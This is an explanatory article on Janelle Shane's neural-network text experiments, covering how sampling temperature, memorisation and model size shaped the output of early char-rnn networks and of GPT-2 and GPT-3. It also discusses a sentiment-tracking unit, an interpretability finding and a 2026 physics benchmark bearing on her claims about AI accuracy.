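Shane's explanation was that a random piece of text from the list is likely to come from the middle of a biography, so an ending is always improbable and the network never gets to one. Suppose that at the end of a sentence the network gives stopping a probability of 0.02 and the most likely continuation 0.30, a ratio of 15 to 1. Under the formula, a temperature of 0.2 raises that ratio to the fifth power, to about 760,000 to 1. The low setting also helps explain the repetition, because once the program is in a loop, like the one in the Dickens opening, it rarely draws a character that would break it.

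At a temperature of 1.0, the biographies did start and end. One was about "Partal Skul", a "Half-Wizard". But they were also full of invented words, such as "seepred", "gruin" and "weaponsly". Lowering the temperature makes every improbable draw rarer, so it reduces misspellings but also makes a story less likely to end.

Shane then tried textgenrnn's word mode, in which the network picks whole words from a fixed vocabulary and so cannot misspell them. Low temperatures still produced endless sentences, and at high temperatures the text made very little sense. Her most coherent text, including a sentence about a wizard "in a small town of stars", came from a version of torch-rnn that writes syllable by syllable.

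The syllable network had the same trouble with endings. *DnD_bios*, the page where Shane shared the biographies, includes samples at two temperatures. The sample at 0.5 reads like the middle of a single biography that never ends. The one at 0.8 has separate characters, each with a name, race and class, including "chef tid", a half-elf fighter, but its sentences are harder to follow.

The sample at 0.5 eventually gets stuck repeating "violent predator rabbit awkwardprobe bleep echo clot blob". The low temperature may have helped sustain the loop, but it probably didn't create the phrase. The word-mode sample, at 1.0, also contains long runs of "blob". Since two different programs repeated the same unusual word, one of the readers' biographies probably already contained the repetition.

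## What did the networks learn, and does the lesson hold for later models?

### From stray letters to recipes

The four samples in the first recipe post on AI Weirdness show the order in which a char-rnn network learned different features of the text. After a few tens of iterations, the network produced scattered characters, mostly lower-case letters, with many line breaks. A network can match these character frequencies before it has learned anything about which letter follows which.

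At the next stage, the network produced lines that looked like ingredients at a glance, such as "2 cup olasto hote" and "1 egg barte, chopped shrild end". It got numbers, units and some common words right but many of the longer words wrong. The ingredients also went on for pages, probably because an ingredient is most likely to be followed by another ingredient, and ending the list at a sensible point requires keeping track of its length.

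The third sample, "Immediately Cares, Heavy Mim", has an ingredient list that stops, followed by directions and a yield, but its parts are in a strange order. The directions start with "Bake until juice", and a credit for the recipe's source appears in the middle of them.

The last sample, "Pears Or To Garnestmeam", is laid out like a complete recipe but contains no pears. The directions use only one of the five listed ingredients, eggs, and call for four where the list has two. The dish starts as browned salmon and later becomes a tart, some casseroles and a cracker pudding. Neighbouring steps do fit together, since the cook covers the dish with plastic wrap before chilling it and serves it near the end. The text is coherent over a sentence or two but not over a paragraph, which is roughly what one would expect from training on 65-character chunks.

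Shane doesn't report the loss on held-out text for this run, so some of the better sentences could be copied from the training data. "Cover lightly with plastic wrap" is the kind of instruction that a large recipe collection repeats many times. But the network is unlikely to have memorised the collection wholesale, because even one as big as the network she later used for paint colours would have had only one weight for every eight or nine characters of recipe text.

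### Shelled whipping cream

*The neural network doesn’t understand ingredients*, a post on AI Weirdness, lists "1 cup shelled whipping cream", "½ cup sifted milk", "1 rosemary, peeled" and "2 tablespoon sherry; julienned" among its ingredients. Shane thought the network had learned only that certain kinds of words tend to follow certain other kinds, and not what any of the words meant.

"Shelled whipping cream" is an error even by the standard of next-character prediction. In recipes, "shelled" comes before pecans, peas and shrimp, and hardly ever before a liquid. A network that predicted recipes better would give cream a very low probability after "shelled", and training pushes the weights that way. The network had learned a class of words that can appear as ingredients, but it had not learned which of them can follow "shelled".

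The bad ingredients show that this network had learned poorly how its words are used. Even a flawless list would not have shown that it knew what the words refer to, because a network could learn from text alone exactly which nouns go with "shelled" and still have no contact with cream, shells or cooking.

### Pickup lines

Early in training, the pickup-line network wrote lines like "De'ver dincing you bangting Won pantt ore", which Engadget reprinted. Shane, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, said it later worked out the basic forms "You must be a … because…" and "Hey baby, wanna…", but never learned the worst lines, most of which depended on wordplay.

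As with the costumes, frequency explains much of this. An opening like "You must be a" occurs in many lines on the list, but a pun depends on the double meaning of one word, which may appear in only one line. The network therefore produced lines with a familiar opening but no pun, such as "You must be a tringle? Cause you're the only thing here." The line closest to a working pun was "Are you a candle? Because you're so hot of the looks with you." It may be an imperfect copy of a candle line on the list, which would explain why its two halves are connected.

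The output was also much nicer than the pickup lines the network was trained on. Shane (2019), in *Can AI learn to flirt?*, an excerpt from her book, says that a network about as complex as a worm's brain could not pick up subtleties such as misogyny or cheesiness. This was lucky in a sense, because nothing in the program screened the lines. The costume network could easily repeat "sexy", a single common word, but the nastiness in the pickup lines mostly depended on puns, which this network failed to reproduce. The book's title, "You look like a thing and I love you", is another of the network's lines.

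### Hand-picked lists and raw samples

Readers saw only what Shane chose to post, and Gizmodo's *Don’t Be Fooled by the ‘Forced a Bot’ Meme* notes that her lists usually needed a human to select the funniest parts. One example is the candy hearts of February 2018, for which Shane had 366 real messages, a list she called "pitifully small" in Popular Science's *STANK LOVE, BEAR WIG, and other sayings from AI-generated candy hearts*. She used dropout to stop the network from memorising them, then had to sort through the output to find good ones. The published results included "STANK LOVE", "TIME HUG" and "SWEAT POO", but the raw text also contained "WEAL O3" and "GIGDY LE".

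She then lengthened the training set by adding some of the generated messages. With "BEAR WIG" and "TEAM BEAR" added to the real "BEAR HUG", the network produced "TIME BEAR" and "HOME BEAR". If she chose the messages she liked, her taste affected what the network learned as well as what readers saw.

Still, she published plenty of unflattering output. The cat-name post on AI Weirdness lists 50 names she thought usable and another 41, including "Clagmlh", "iiia" and "Retchion", under two headings for backup choices. She also published unfiltered spell samples and long stretches of the character biographies, and she put several training sets online, so other people can repeat the training.

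Shane's selected lists are decent evidence of the kinds of thing the networks could and couldn't do, but poor evidence of how often they did it. The lists don't show what share of the output was funny, or even legible. Without a held-out test or a count of exact copies from the training data, it is also hard to say how much of the best material was new.

### "I forced a bot"

In June 2018 the comedy writer Keaton Patti posted a script for an Olive Garden commercial, supposedly written by a bot that had watched over 1,000 hours of the restaurant chain's advertisements. Shane argued on Twitter that a human had written it. In giving her reasons, which ScienceAlert (2018) reported, she effectively described what her own networks did.

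Shane thought a person had written the script, partly because of the claimed training data. A thousand hours would take 120,000 different 30-second commercials, and a network trained on video would produce video, not stage directions. The script also kept the same characters throughout, whereas a network, whose memory she put at perhaps a couple of sentences, would have introduced people and then dropped them. She said that network text tends to "mimic the surface appearance of things" without the meaning behind them, but the script's jokes, though absurd, fitted together.

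She added that for many years a well-written story with a coherent plot and clever wordplay would mean that a human had done most of the work. What she said about memory started to go out of date within nine months. In March 2019 she retrained GPT-2, a pretrained language model from OpenAI, on her readers' Dungeons & Dragons biographies. One result in *D&D character bios* keeps the name of its wizard, Phryk, for two paragraphs and returns to an earlier detail about a ship full of fish. It isn't a good story, and other samples got stuck repeating phrases like "imprisoned and imprisoned for a period of time".

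That same month Shane tried GLTR, a detector of machine-written text, on her older work. GLTR uses GPT-2 to measure how predictable each word in a text is, on the theory that machines write more predictably than people. According to AI Weirdness (2019), it correctly flagged GPT-2's own writing. But by its measure her small network's biographies looked human, and lowering the temperature made only a slight difference. GPT-2 could not predict nonsense such as one biography's "he was a child to the forest to the local tavern", and GLTR could not distinguish nonsense from originality.

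### A unit that tracked sentiment

"Surface appearance" is a fair description of what the recipe network learned, but it may not describe everything a character-level network can learn. In April 2017, a month before Shane's paint colours, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described a recurrent network that also predicted text one character (strictly, one byte) at a time. It had 4,096 hidden units and trained for about a month on 82 million Amazon reviews, which totalled 38 billion bytes, more than a thousand times as much text as Shane's recipes.

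The network received only the text of the reviews, with no labels showing which were favourable. After training, the researchers used labelled reviews to fit a simple classifier to the hidden state and found that a single unit carried most of the information the classifier needed. They could sort IMDB film reviews into positive and negative by checking whether that unit's value was above or below a threshold.

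| Method | IMDB reviews classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Counts of words and short phrases | 91.87% |
| The sentiment unit alone | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
| Best earlier result | 94.09% |

A classifier using the whole hidden state got 91.8 per cent right on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of single sentences from film reviews. The previous record was 90.2 per cent.

The researchers also fixed the unit at its positive or negative value while the network generated text, and the reviews came out mostly favourable or unfavourable to match. A "negative" review could still begin with "Great little item". This experiment is more informative than the accuracy figures because it shows that the network used the unit's value to choose its next characters.

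A next-character predictor may develop such a unit because tracking the writer's opinion lowers its loss. Whether a review ends in "Highly recommended" or "Very disappointed" depends on that opinion. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a scaled-up version of the quotation-tracking cell that Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei had found two years earlier.

It is debatable how deep this learning goes. The unit beat a method based on counting words and short phrases by less than half a percentage point, so much of its work could have been tallying positive and negative words. On a large set of Yelp reviews, phrase counting scored 95.64 per cent and the full hidden state 95.22. The network was also poor at judging how similar in meaning two sentences about pictures were, a kind of text absent from its training data. *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, a later examination of the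 same unit, urges caution about reading meanings into individual neurons.

Keeping track of opinion still goes beyond spelling and word order, and the network learned to do it without being explicitly trained to. A small network and a small training set explain the nonsense in Shane's recipes better than any fixed limit on what next-character prediction can teach.

Since that study, researchers have found more elaborate representations in much larger models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to finish about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. Inside the model they found activity corresponding to Texas, a word that was not in the prompt. When they replaced this with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, which would not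 happen if it were only tallying words.

### Cat names and candy hearts with GPT-2

Pretrained models let Shane return to her old subjects with a system that could already write English. She either fine-tuned the model, training it further on a list, or prompted it with a few examples and let it continue.

Shane repeated the cat name experiment with GPT-2 in June 2019. Language Log's *Cat names from GPT-2* (2019) quotes her explanation that the earlier network had only about 8,000 cat names to train on, too few to learn which letter combinations to avoid. GPT-2 mostly avoided them. AI Weirdness (2019) lists its suggestions, which included "Warning Signs", "Thou Shalt" and "Kill All Humans".

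Shane fine-tuned GPT-2 on 236 names of self-aware spaceships from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. She had to stop after six iterations, which took a few seconds, because the model was already starting to memorise the list. GPT-2 could already spell and needed only to learn which words went together, whereas a char-rnn network has to learn to spell before it can copy a name. Shane selected the best of the new names, including "Friendly Head Crusher" and "8 Angry Doughnut Feelings".

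For the candy hearts, Shane skipped fine-tuning and typed real messages into a website that ran GPT-2. The model's continuations included "HOW TO DRESS LIKE A BAT" and "AMERICAN OCEAN CABBAGE DELIGHT" (AI Weirdness, *This time I DIDN'T train a neural net to generate candy hearts*). Some read like song lyrics, band names or ringtones, and many were far too long to print on a sweet. Telling the model that these were candy heart messages didn't help.

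The small network made roughly the opposite mistakes. "STANK LOVE" and most of the network's misspellings fit on a heart because it was trained only on candy-heart messages. GPT-2 had the vocabulary, but its only cue to the genre was a few lines of capitals. The two experiments used different methods as well as different models, so they don't show how GPT-2 would have done after training on the 366 messages.

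### Pickup lines and paint colours with GPT-3

Shane put off repeating her pickup-line experiment. The Next Web's *These GPT-3 pick-up lines are better than the sleaze and cheese* (2021) quotes her worry that "more competent means more humanlike, which in this case means worse", or that a new model would copy existing lines from the internet. In March 2021 she tried four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, with a prompt introducing the year's top pickup lines.

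Ada, the smallest, produced what looked like shopping listings, such as "2017 Rugboat 2-tone Neck Tie Shirt". DaVinci, the largest, offered to summarise the plot of *Back to the Future II*. Curie, the second largest, came nearest to what Shane had feared. Shane called it "the closest to depressing online pickup line lists", according to The Independent's *‘You’re looking good today. Want snacks?’*. So stock phrasing did not simply increase with model size, at least in the lines she published.

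Stefanie Ullmann, a language researcher at Cambridge, includes "You look like a thing and I love you" among her examples of GPT-3's lines. Shane's char-rnn network produced the same line in 2017, and by 2021 it was the title of a book. If GPT-3 did generate the line, it could have been repeating the earlier network's output.

Copying was a clearer problem with the paint colours. In *New AI paint colors* (AI Weirdness, 2022), Shane reports that large internet-trained models, given a list of real colours, responded with others copied from online lists or only slightly changed. To get anything entertaining from GPT-3, she had to prompt it with the garbled names from her 2017 network.

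After seeing only a couple of examples, the models added red, green and blue values without being told to. Ada did this badly, giving "Painted Batman" a red value of 2179, where the maximum is 255, and "Starbat" four numbers instead of three. The 2017 network was writing valid values by its first checkpoint.

Memorisation was harder to detect in later models. When char-rnn copied a spell, Shane could find the original among the 365 names in its training data. GPT-3 had learned from a huge amount of web text that she could not search, and a copied line might look like a good new one. Better spelling also removed much of the comedy. Slides for a 2023 talk at Northeastern University show the candy hearts of 2018 beside ChatGPT's and describe commercial AI systems as "confident bullshitters, not bumbling failures".

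### Sounding correct and being correct

In Scientific American's *Please Don't Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, an interview printed in a 2025 special edition, Shane says that the kinds of mistakes AI makes have stayed the same since the beginning. She attributes this to training, which rewards a model for sounding correct and being probable, with nothing fundamental to tie it to the truth. She concludes that generative AI is a bad choice for anything where the correct answer matters.

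Shane's main example is a giraffe born without spots at a Tennessee zoo in 2023. Image-labelling programs described its coat as spotted. There were hardly any pictures of spotless giraffes online, and she considers the mistake informative because the programs had not had a chance to memorise this case.

Unpublished physics problems offer a similar test. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 of them from specialists, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess and, as far as they knew, not publicly available. A world expert would typically need about a day or less to solve one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone but able to search the web and write and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. Without the web it got 46. The researchers had first marked several correct answers wrong because the experts' own solutions contained errors.

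This counts heavily against Shane's conclusion that such systems are unsuitable wherever correctness matters, and it weakens the argument behind that conclusion. A model first trained to predict text can go on to answer new questions correctly, at least when it can run calculations. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which rewards a model for being right, so training is no longer only about "sounding correct".

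The physics results have less bearing on her warning about looking things up. The physicists could check each answer against a worked solution, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a plant is poisonous to dogs usually has nothing to check the answer against. The results also do not show how often such an answer would be wrong. Chandra and colleagues found that most agents did almost as well without the web, even on problems that rely on formulas from particular papers. They infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature, which fits Shane's view that much of what models do still depends on memorisation.

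Some of the errors resemble the giraffe example. One problem concerned a four-dimensional spacetime, but the closest published paper used five dimensions. Two of the weaker agents, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the paper's five-dimensional formulas unchanged. On a different problem, Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a published paper, although the question specified other values. Astra solved both problems with the same access to the web.
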